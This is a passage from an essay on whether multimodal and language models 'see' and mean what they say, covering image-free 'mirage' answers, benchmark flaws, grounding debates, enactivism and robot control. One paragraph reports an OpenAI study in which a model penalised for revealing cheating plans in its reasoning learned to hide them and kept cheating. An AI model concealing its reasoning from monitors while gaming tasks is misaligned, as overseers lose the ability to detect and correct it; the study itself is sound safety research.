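The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without attaching any images, 200 times for each kind. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among its most common answers. But the prompts contained the line "number of image attachments: 1", so the model had been told that an image was there. The danger is still real, because a failed upload could easily produce such a prompt. The companies' own chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the versions for programmers did, until the researchers added the same kind of line.

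In a second experiment, four leading models answered six established benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues also made "clean" versions of three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's scores were as follows.

| Benchmark | Without images | With images | With images, clean version |
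| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

The share of accuracy that a model keeps exaggerates how much it gets from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 kept 63 per cent of its accuracy. These questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Above that level, GPT-5.1 kept 22.9 of its 51 points, or 45 per cent.

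Luck also affects the clean versions. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent, of the questions. Asadi and colleagues removed 75 per cent of MMMU-Pro, and much of that could be due to chance. The remaining questions are unusually hard, since all three models answered them wrongly from the text alone. The 15.4 per cent on microscopy is therefore not a fair estimate of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the clean scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

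Their most striking result came from a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and scored over 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that described features of the X-rays.

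The small model had learned from 100,000 examples how the benchmark's questions and wrong options tend to go together with its answers, not how to diagnose patients without X-rays. The radiologists had to answer from the images. The result therefore shows a weakness in ReXVQA and is a reason not to choose a hospital's software by its score there, but it is little evidence of how skilled radiologists are.

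Benchmark designers already knew that models can guess, and some screen their questions by asking a model to answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that this screening misses too many guessable questions. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model behaving as though an image exists draws on patterns it doesn't use when openly guessing. They didn't examine the model's internals to confirm this.

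### When the image is there

This leaves open how models behave when they do receive the image. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the study as evidence that jobs which depend on visual understanding, such as an architect's or a film editor's, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. Asadi and colleagues make the narrower claim that current benchmarks often can't show whether a model used the image, and they write that they aren't claiming models never do.

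Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave about 4,750 questions to five models, once with the image and once without it. These are average scores for some subjects.

| Subject | Without the image | With the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| Infographics | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays | 31% | 67% |
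| Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
| Expert medical questions | 41% | 43% |

The figures are rough because one of the five models often returned nothing, and the comparison leaves those questions out. But models clearly use images when the answer is printed in them, since a model that ignored the image couldn't go from 12 to 89 per cent on documents. On the microscopy questions, which were multiple choice, the image added only three points, so a laboratory can learn almost nothing from a good score there about whether the model can read its slides.

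Ahmed and colleagues trace the difference to training. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it, and prove that their average penalties differ by

I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that nine out of ten questions of some kind have the answer "yes", and that the image always settles the matter. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33. A model that reads the image perfectly has a penalty of zero. If the question asks for an invoice number that could equally well be any of 1,000 values, ignoring the image costs ln 1,000, or 6.9. Ignoring the invoice is therefore about 21 times as costly, and a model can do well on the first kind of question without ever learning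 to look.

Training data also rarely include questions whose image is missing, so the model has little chance to learn to point this out. To test this explanation, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on questions shown with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image, and rewarded them for declining to answer in the last three cases. Before fine-tuning, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45 to 88 per cent of such cases. Afterwards they did so in 3 to 18 per cent. The method even worked on a Llama model that keeps images out of the token sequence.

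In one of the models, further training on ordinary questions paired with the right images raised the rate of mirages from 45 to 96 per cent. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions in general didn't help either. Reducing mirages required training on blank and wrong images.

The fix also made the models decline to answer questions about some valid images. Across four training runs of one model, this happened in 3.5 to 25 per cent of cases. That model still answered about 24 per cent of questions shown with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, but almost none shown with a black image. Noticing that an image doesn't fit a detailed question takes more vision than noticing that it is black, which takes very little.

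The mirage is thus mostly evidence about what developers rewarded. Neither it nor a high benchmark score is enough to show whether models can use images.

It is less clear what happens inside a model during a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds. In one, the model works out the answer from the wording of the question. In the other, its internal states function as they would if a particular image were present. The researchers trained classifiers to use the internal states of two models that had received the image to tell mirage-like answers from others. On radiology questions, the best classifiers, which compared matched pairs of answers, were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time. However, the researchers counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one with and without the image. A model could also give matching answers if it used the image and the image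 happened to fit its expectation. They present the false inner image as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the internal states and observing the result.

### Simple shapes and familiar illusions

Another way to separate vision from knowledge is to give models visual tasks that require almost no knowledge. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models on seven such tasks, including counting how many times two lines cross and identifying which letter in a word is circled in red. People should get all of them right. The models averaged 58 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for chance. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 78 per cent. On counting overlapping pentagons, the average was 31 per cent.

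"Blind" was the wrong word even then, since most models did much better, some almost perfectly, once the researchers put more space between the shapes. In a follow-up on two small open models, a simple classifier could solve two of the tasks from the vision encoder's output with over 99 per cent accuracy. The encoder had kept the information, and the language model failed to turn it into the right words. This was evidence against the researchers' earlier suspicion that the encoder loses exact positions because it processes the image without the question.

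Current models have largely solved this test. Qwen, the AI group at Alibaba, reported in 2026 that its model Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.5. The questions have been public since 2024, so some of the gain may come from training on similar ones.

A newer test, BabyVision, has 388 questions on abilities that children develop early, such as following a line through a tangle. It was very hard for models in early 2026. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported scores of 34.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 14.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The best model scored 20.5 per cent at counting stacked blocks, while people scored 100 per cent.

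By August, Qwen had reported a score of 65.7 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, more than double its predecessor's 28.9, on the same basic architecture. That counts against Marcus's view that progress requires entirely new techniques. The score rose to 85.6 with a setting labelled "CI", probably a code interpreter, which would let the model run programs on the image. If so, part of the gain came from something more like a second look at the image. Progress is uneven, though, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.6 per cent in the same comparison but did far better on scientific charts.

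Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs (2025) found the same unevenness when they gave leading models of the time 51 tests that clinicians and vision scientists use on people. They took the tests from six collections and compared the models' results with those of healthy adults. The models were excellent at naming objects in ordinary views. On more basic abilities, such as judging simple properties of lines and shapes, they often scored low enough that a clinician would diagnose a deficit in a person. A patient who could name almost anything but had trouble comparing two lines would be very unusual. The pattern is less surprising in a model trained on captioned pictures, because captions name objects and seldom mention the angle of a line.

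These tests predate the recent gains, so the deficits they found may have shrunk. Caution is still warranted, because people who watch a model recognise a rare bird will assume that it can also tell which of two birds is nearer, as a human normally could. A model can have the first ability without the second, so anyone who needs the second has to test it separately.

When a model judges two equal lines to be unequal in a drawing that fools people, this doesn't establish that it processes the drawing as people do. It may have recognised a famous illusion and repeated what people write about it. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Tomer Ullman (2024) gave models pictures that resemble famous illusions but aren't illusions, such as circles that look different in size because they are, or a duck that can't also be seen as a rabbit. Many models treated them as the famous illusions anyway. As in the mirage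 study, what the text made likely overrode what the image showed.

### Where models and people agree

The way models group objects gives better evidence of likeness. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) used a task where a person or model picks the odd one out of three objects, such as a spoon, a hammer and a rabbit. They collected 4.7 million choices from a language model and a multimodal model, covering 1,854 objects, and worked out 66 dimensions along which each model seemed to compare them. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is an animal or a food. The resulting map of objects resembled the one that researchers had derived from people's choices, and it partly matched activity patterns in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

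The result shows more than a similarity in outputs, because the choices reveal a structure that nobody programmed in. The text-only model, which received the objects as words, also had a good deal of this structure, so much of it can evidently come from what people write about spoons and rabbits. The study therefore supports the claim that models organise object concepts somewhat as people do, but it doesn't show that a model finds the spoon in a particular photograph the way a person would.

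Human sight also fails in ways that resemble the models' failures. Patients with Anton syndrome have lost their sight through damage to the visual areas of the brain, but insist that they can see. They describe the room or a visitor's clothes, often wrongly, without intending to deceive. A model's mirage is outwardly similar, because it is also a confident description with no visual input behind it. The syndrome shows that even a person can describe a scene fluently without seeing it.

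But the causes are different. The patient has lost an ability, can't recognize the loss, and will usually keep denying it when a doctor points it out. GPT-5.1 changed how it answered after a single sentence about the missing image, and a model that describes an absent X-ray can still read a scanned document when given one.

Inattentional blindness is the opposite failure, missing something in plain view. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999), people counted the passes between basketball players in a video, and about half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) put a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for nodules. Twenty missed the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it.

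Radiologists who are looking for one thing can miss another, but nobody concludes from this that they can't see. Hospitals know roughly when such misses happen, so they can plan for them. Models' failures call for the same treatment. A single absurd mistake shows little about whether a model sees, but users can learn when not to rely on it from a study of which images it gets wrong and under which instructions.

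### "Hallucination" and the visual system as metaphors

People also use the language of perception for models that take in no images at all. The most common example is "hallucination", for output that is false or has no basis. The word had a more positive sense in computer vision. In 2000, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described a program that "hallucinated" faces, meaning that it added plausible detail to blurred pictures of them. The invented detail was welcome to someone who wanted a sharper picture, but not to someone trying to identify a suspect.

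Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception with no external cause. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo (2023) objected that the word is inaccurate for language models, which have no sensory perceptions, and that using it this way adds to the stigma of mental illness. Hicks and his colleagues preferred "bullshit". Other critics prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with something false that the speaker believes. That term fits an invented reference better than "hallucination" does, although it still implies a memory and a believer.

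The same loop produces both true and false output, so "hallucination" is also misleading in suggesting that false output comes from a fault. A chatbot that names the right day for an appointment without checking the diary does the same thing as when it names the wrong day. Developers who think of hallucinations as malfunctions may look for a broken part, when often the chatbot lacks a source to check.

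Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for invented details in an otherwise valid situation, such as a false citation in a real essay, and "mirage" when the situation itself is invented. The psychiatric meaning of "hallucination" would suggest the reverse, since describing an image that doesn't exist is closer to perceiving without a stimulus. "Mirage" is also an imperfect fit, because a mirage on a hot road is made of real light, which a camera can photograph. The distinction is still useful because the two problems have different remedies. Someone has to check the reference to catch a false citation, while catching a missing image requires software that confirms the upload.

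Robinson and Lawrence think that treating language models as minds misleads people about the models' agency, and they propose the human visual system as a better metaphor for how models handle text. The eye takes in detail from only a small area, yet people have the impression of seeing a complete scene. Similarly, a language model fills in missing information, and the fluent result gives an impression of complete knowledge. On this view, its false statements are more like visual illusions than lies. They use the example of the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object in which each corner looks possible but the whole object is impossible. In a conversation with a model, each reply can likewise fit the one before even though the replies as a whole are inconsistent.

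They also suggest a new tool that would map the concepts behind a model's answer, much as eye trackers show which parts of a face people rely on to recognise it. The map could show a user where the model had little information to rely on.

The comparison has weaknesses as an account of process. The eye can look at only one place at a time, whereas a language model's attention layers can draw on all the text so far at every step. A map of attention would show which earlier tokens the network drew on, but researchers would need interventions like those of Lindsey and colleagues to find out which of them affected the output. Visual illusions also fool nearly everyone in the same way, which is why scientists can use them to study the visual system. By contrast, when Asadi and colleagues asked several models the same question about a celestial object in an image without supplying the image, one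 answered Mars, another Saturn and a third the Moon.

Robinson and Lawrence themselves point out another difference, which is the most useful part of their proposal. Someone who doubts an illusion can measure the lines, because the drawing is there for everyone to look at, but a model's answer has no such shared object to check it against unless someone supplies one. Their example is the Equational Theories project, in which mathematicians split a large problem into parts and worked on them separately using software. They could rely on one another's work because everyone could check it against the same formal proofs. For a chatbot's everyday answers, a document or database record can serve the same purpose if the user can open it.

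## Bodies, experience and the meaning of words

People who describe the taste of a lemon have usually tasted one, but a language model can describe it equally well without being able to taste. Critics infer, for different reasons, that the word "lemon" means nothing when a model outputs it. Some say that nothing connects the model's word to actual lemons. Others say that the word's meaning includes what lemons taste, smell and feel like, which no model has experienced. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from what living bodies do in the world, think that using language is also something living bodies do, so a system without a body isn't using language at all. A good reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

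### The dictionary and the octopus

The worry about connecting words to things is older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, and nothing in the book connects any of them to a horse or a tree. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Gunkel uses the dictionary to illustrate how signs get meaning from one another, whereas Harnad used it to argue that they can't get all their meaning that way.

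Harnad was writing about programs that followed hand-written rules for handling symbols, and he proposed tying the symbols to input from the senses. In *Language writ large* (2025), he maintains that language models also completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words to things by sensing and acting. He suggests that some of the models' apparent depth comes from constraints that language has at a large scale.

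Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never connected the signals for "coconut" with a coconut.

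Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The thought experiment's prediction about performance hasn't held up, leaving only the intuition that even perfect replies would mean nothing. The octopus also had much less to learn from, since it overheard only two people, while a language model trains on cookbooks, engineering manuals and millions of people's accounts of what they have seen and done.

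### How a model's words could refer to things

People use "grounding" for several different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate. For the word "dog", they are:

- *Referential grounding*, which connects the word to dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding*, which connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements.
- *Relational grounding*, which connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
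- *Communicative grounding*, by which two speakers make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- *Epistemic grounding*, which connects it to a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's dictionary problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. The same objection applies to Harnad's own solution. A stored image of a dog is also a representation, so we still have to explain what makes it an image of dogs.

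To explain what that something is, they use theories that philosophers developed for brains. On these theories, an internal state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and learning or selection has given the state the job of tracking the thing. Having this job makes error possible. For example, evolution selected some cells in the visual cortex because they fire when an edge is in view. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is in view.

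A language model gets its information about the world through people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have handled it and passed the word along. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in that chain. It is harder to show that the model's job involves the world, because a base model's job is to predict tokens, and it succeeds or fails by matching a text, whatever the world is like. Fine-tuning can change this, because if raters reward truthful answers, a false answer fails at something the model was trained to do.

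A critic can reply that raters may reward answers that merely sound convincing, so the model has only acquired the function of pleasing them. Like the charge of bullshit, this objection applies more to careless rating than to training on checked answers. The strength of the case for reference therefore varies between models and, within the same model, between subjects.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a different point, that it is unclear what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference doesn't amount to understanding, since the cells that represent edges understand nothing. But successful reference does mean that when a chatbot gives the wrong boiling point for water, its answer is a mistake about water, and not just an unusual string of characters that a reader happens to interpret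 that way.

They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Suppose implants recorded everything millions of people saw, heard, felt and did over their lives, and engineers trained a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's internal state for "dog" would have rich links to sights and sounds, but the network would still be learning from records of other people's dealings with dogs. SayCan, a 2022 system, is a real example. It used a language model to split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so on this account the robot's body did nothing to ground the model's words.

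Felix Hill and colleagues (2020) came closer to what the theory requires. Their agent moved around a simulated room and was told the name, such as "dax", of each unfamiliar object it looked at. It then had to pick up a dax when asked, and received a reward only if it did. The agent's success therefore depended on connecting the word with the object, although its body and its whole world were simulated.

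### Comparing people's ratings with models' ratings

Even if a model's words refer to things, they may lack what experience adds. Psychologists can measure part of this by asking people how strongly they associate a word with, for example, smell or the use of the hands, and then asking a model the same questions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for about 4,400 words and 18 features, using other researchers' ratings from over 4,000 people. Seven of the features, such as how pleasant or how concrete something is, aren't directly about the senses or movement. Six concern the senses and five parts of the body.

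People don't agree perfectly with one another either. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how well a model agreed with individual people with how well pairs of people agreed. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not directly sensory or motor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
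| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models succeeded in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six successes for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For ratings of how much a word involves the feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the final version, a feature's association with vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains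 over GPT-3.5 and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

This fits the idea that pictures supplied something text lacked, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, later performed about as well as GPT-4. Images therefore can't be the only way to improve. The poor motor scores may mean that a learner needs a body to find out what the legs contribute to an idea, or perhaps people seldom write it down. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on a portion of the human ratings substantially improved models' sensorimotor ratings, which suggests that a learner can get a good deal of this information from written numbers.

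Because the models kept answering that they had no body and so couldn't experience a word through it, the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it that way. A high score therefore shows knowledge about human experience, and a model could get every rating right without any sensory experience of its own.

Newer models rate words much more as people do, but their word associations still differ from people's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 features, the best reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. The models also gave whatever came to mind in response to abstract words such as "justice", and the researchers sorted the answers into types. On this task the best model reached only 0.38, against a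 ceiling of about 0.97. A second experiment with other words and types gave 0.37 against 0.92. The models named more related words than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states.

Larger models were better at rating but no better at the free task. Part of the gap between models and people comes from training models to be assistants, rather than from their lack of a body, since base models came moderately closer to people than fine-tuned ones did. In two small Gemma models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features that sometimes tracked people's ratings more closely than the models' own answers did. The models contained the information but didn't use it as a person would. This is a real difference in process, but it is weaker evidence about meaning, because someone who associates "justice" with law books and never with anger still means justice by the word.

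### What blind people know about colour

People who have been blind since birth provide a test of how far language can replace experience. Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups judged, for example, that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour has a purpose and a car's usually doesn't. These findings are nearly the reverse of John Locke's view that blind people could learn isolated facts about colours but not understand them.

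Language models can learn how colours relate to one another from text too. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them, and it produced good codes for names it hadn't been shown. It had evidently already learned the relations between colours, so a few examples were enough for it to match the other names to codes.

When a blind pedestrian who has never seen red says that the light is red, the sentence is about the colour of the light, and a sighted companion can rely on it. Anyone who says that a model can't mean red because it has never seen red has to say the same of the pedestrian, or find another difference between them. There are many possible differences, including that the pedestrian has other senses, learned the word from people while crossing roads with them, and could get hurt if the light is green for the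 traffic.

### Language as something living bodies do

Those differences are what matters to enactivists. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that a language isn't an object that anyone could extract from a pile of text. It is a practice, for which they use the verb "languaging", and it has features that language models lack:

- *Embodiment.* Children learn words in physical games and routines with the people who look after them. When words fail, adults can fall back on shared experience.
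- *Participation.* Speakers build a conversation together and repair it as they go. One study they cite found that someone asks for clarification every 84 seconds on average.
- *Precariousness.* A living body breaks down unless its own activity keeps it going, and a person's standing among others is fragile too. Speakers therefore have something to gain or lose, while a model has "nothing at stake".

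They compare a chatbot with a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The player never reaches an edge, but the landscape doesn't correspond to a real place, and the texture of a wall blurs when the player walks right up to it. In the same way, they say, a chatbot's answers become vague or false when a user asks for finer detail.

Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak, the coded wording people use to get past automated moderation. On platforms that filter or demote posts containing certain words, users have written "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for sex workers and "leg booty" for LGBT+. They invent these words because they urgently want to discuss the subject, and others understand them because they share the same situation. Birhane and McGann accept that a model can pick up such a word from a prompt, but they think it can't effectively invent one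 because it has no pressing need to keep a conversation going.

In a short reply, *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Downes objects that nobody holds the assumptions the original paper attacks, which are that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. This is probably right about most researchers, but the argument about stakes doesn't depend on those assumptions.

Algospeak can be tested more directly, because training can penalise a model for what it writes. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating. A system without a body had changed its language to get past a filter, and no one had asked it to. But the model had no community that shared its way of writing, and the experiment gives no reason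 to think that it wanted to be understood. Evading the filter is the easier part of algospeak, and Birhane and McGann's argument still has support from the harder part, which is agreeing on a new word with other people who need it.

### Letters and paralysis

The argument that language requires a body still allows for penfriends who have never met, because both of them have bodies. Someone reading a letter about toothache understands it partly because they have teeth too. Birhane and McGann add that reading draws on bodily capacities such as emotional resonance and a feeling for rhythm.

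This reply answers the objection about letters, but it also implies that the body's contribution lies outside the text. A model could produce the same letter word for word. Birhane and McGann would call the model's version a fabrication because of how it was produced, even if every sentence were accurate. Their argument is therefore about where the words come from, and a reader who only wants to know whether to follow the letter's advice about toothache needs other evidence.

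Severe paralysis is a harder test of whether language depends on bodily experience. In 1995 a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby able to move little except his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. Bauby had moved normally until then, but some children never can. Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll (2002) reported that toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely weakens the muscles, were ahead of their age in language. So language can't depend in any simple way on walking around and handling things.

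An enactivist can accept all this. Bauby still felt pain and loneliness, and the toddlers had parents who held them and talked to them. Nobody has ever learned a language without a living body, so human cases can show what happens without one bodily contribution, such as sight or movement, but never without all of them. If the argument requires only a living body with something at stake, it avoids proving too much, and it then rests almost entirely on precariousness.

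"Meaning" covers both what a sentence says and why it matters to somebody. "Your house is on fire" matters to the owner but not to the alarm system that sends the message. Precariousness explains this difference well, but it doesn't explain why the message would fail to say that the house is on fire. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) notes that informed people still disagree about how much grounding contributes to meaning, even in humans, so anyone who holds that grounding is essential can't simply assume this when discussing machines.

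### Whether language carries a model of the world

Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that most theories underrate what a learner can get from words. A vocabulary is a stock of distinctions that earlier people found useful, and learning them is much easier than inventing them. Number words are their clearest example, since almost anyone can learn to count but few people could invent a system of exact numbers. Deaf adults who have grown up without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers.

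Lupyan et al. also draw on other evidence from humans. Deaf children who aren't exposed to a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what others think. Adults who lose language after a stroke can find it hard to pick out one feature that things share, such as the colour of cherries and bricks. Experiments also show that people learn a category more easily if it has a name. Lupyan et al. conclude that a powerful enough learner that has to predict text will acquire a compressed model of the world as people see it, because the world helped shape the text.

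This is a good answer to the dictionary and octopus thought experiments. Patterns in text aren't closed off from the world as the thought experiments suggest, and GPT-3's colour codes are an example of what a learner can recover from them. The same idea also makes sense of Xu and colleagues' results, since any compression loses detail, and text might lose the most detail about things people rarely describe, such as how the hips move in climbing a ladder, even though everybody can do it.

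Lupyan et al.'s view doesn't answer Birhane and McGann, who are concerned with taking part in language rather than with how much knowledge it contains. It also still gives bodies a role. On their view, a new learner doesn't need a body, but the distinctions in a vocabulary had to come from people who had one and who did things like eat, fall and count sheep.

Barenholtz goes much further in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), arguing that because a model can produce coherent language from the relations between words alone, human language isn't grounded in the world either, and works by generating more language and, eventually, action. But being able to predict a pattern without knowing its cause doesn't show that it has no cause. Someone could learn to predict high tide from old tide tables without knowing that the moon moves the water. Similarly, a model can learn from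 text that "red" occurs near "blood" and "firetruck", but the words occur together largely because people have seen blood and fire trucks.

### Counting the bytes

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that text is simply too small a source. In 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared what a four-year-old has seen with what a large language model has read. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun allowed each fibre ten bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. That gives

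2 × 1,000,000 × 10 × 57,600,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun assumed the model was trained on ten trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore received over 50 times as much data, and LeCun concluded that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, over three times as many as LeCun assumed, and a typical English token has about four characters, each taking up a byte. The rate for the eye is uncertain too. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second. For two eyes, that is 2.5 million bytes a second, compared with LeCun's 20 million.

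| Assumptions | Child's vision | Model's text | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun's | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 58 |
| LeCun's rate for the eye, Qwen3's text | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.44 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 8 |
| Koch's rate for the eye, Qwen3's text | 1.44 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.44 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1 |

The exact tie in the last row is a coincidence of round numbers, but it shows that the count shouldn't be given much weight. Critics also object to counting bytes at all. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes by LeCun's estimate and learns very little, whereas a hundred-byte sentence can contain a finding that took researchers years. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to discover. That is a reason to expect video to be good training material, but not to measure knowledge by the number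 of bytes.

Blind children are the hardest case for LeCun's argument. They receive none of this visual data and may start talking somewhat later, but they learn language and grow up to reason about colour as Kim's participants did. LeCun can reply that touch and hearing also supply a great deal of data. But then human-level intelligence doesn't require a million billion bytes of vision, and the argument has to be about contact with the world through at least one sense. The argument might still explain why children need so few words, since they already know a good deal about dogs when they hear "dog", while a model has to learn from text both what dogs are and what the word means.

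### Giving a model a body

Engineers can now test some of these claims by connecting models to robots. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that language models were improving quickly at controlling robots, and that newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies and at turning images and other sensory input into suitable actions.

Performance depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot, though. The models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and even the leading ones couldn't control a humanoid without a controller already trained to move it. When they supervised such a controller, they could complete real navigation and handling tasks. People divide the work in a similar way, since someone who decides to cross a room doesn't plan each muscle movement, but in a person both parts developed together in one body.

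These results count against Birhane and McGann's claim that using a model's output to understand the real world is like navigating it with a randomly generated game, since a robot can cross a real room by following a model's instructions, with corrections from a camera. The results are also a reason not to read too much into the ratings of words, because a model can be poor at judging how much a concept involves the legs and still guide a robot to a table.

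Robots also don't need every sense that people use. The designer of a test for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. They had learned from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, such training is somewhat like learning from the imaginary implant's recordings. A robot that also learned from whether its own key turned in the lock would have a better claim to know what "key" refers to.

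Even so, a robot isn't vulnerable in the way a person is. Suppose a humanoid falls downstairs and breaks an arm. The model that controls it may be running in a data centre, with its weights unchanged, and can control another humanoid that afternoon. *Robot-Use Agents* describes language models operating robots much as they operate other software tools, and a broken tool is an expense for its owner. A person who breaks an arm is in pain, can't work and can't switch to another body.

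A robot that recharges itself when its battery runs low looks a little more precarious, but if its battery dies, someone can recharge it and restart it unchanged. Engineers could get closer to what enactivists describe by building a software agent that has to earn the money for its own servers by talking to customers, and that nobody will restart if the money runs out. What it says would then affect whether it continues to exist, even though it has no limbs. Birhane and McGann allow that engineers may one day build artificial linguistic agents, so they could accept this as a step towards one. If they replied that only an organism that produces its own parts would qualify, they would have to explain why growing new cells matters for conversation.

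Controlling a body and having one that can be harmed therefore bear on different questions. Control lets a model check its words against things and gives those words effects, although some theories of agency don't require a body for that. Vulnerability bears on whether anything matters to the system itself. People who work near a robot have reason to care about its control of its body even if it isn't vulnerable in this sense, since a humanoid that can't feel pain can still drop a crate on someone's foot.

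## Agency: whether there is a speaker behind the text, and when text becomes action

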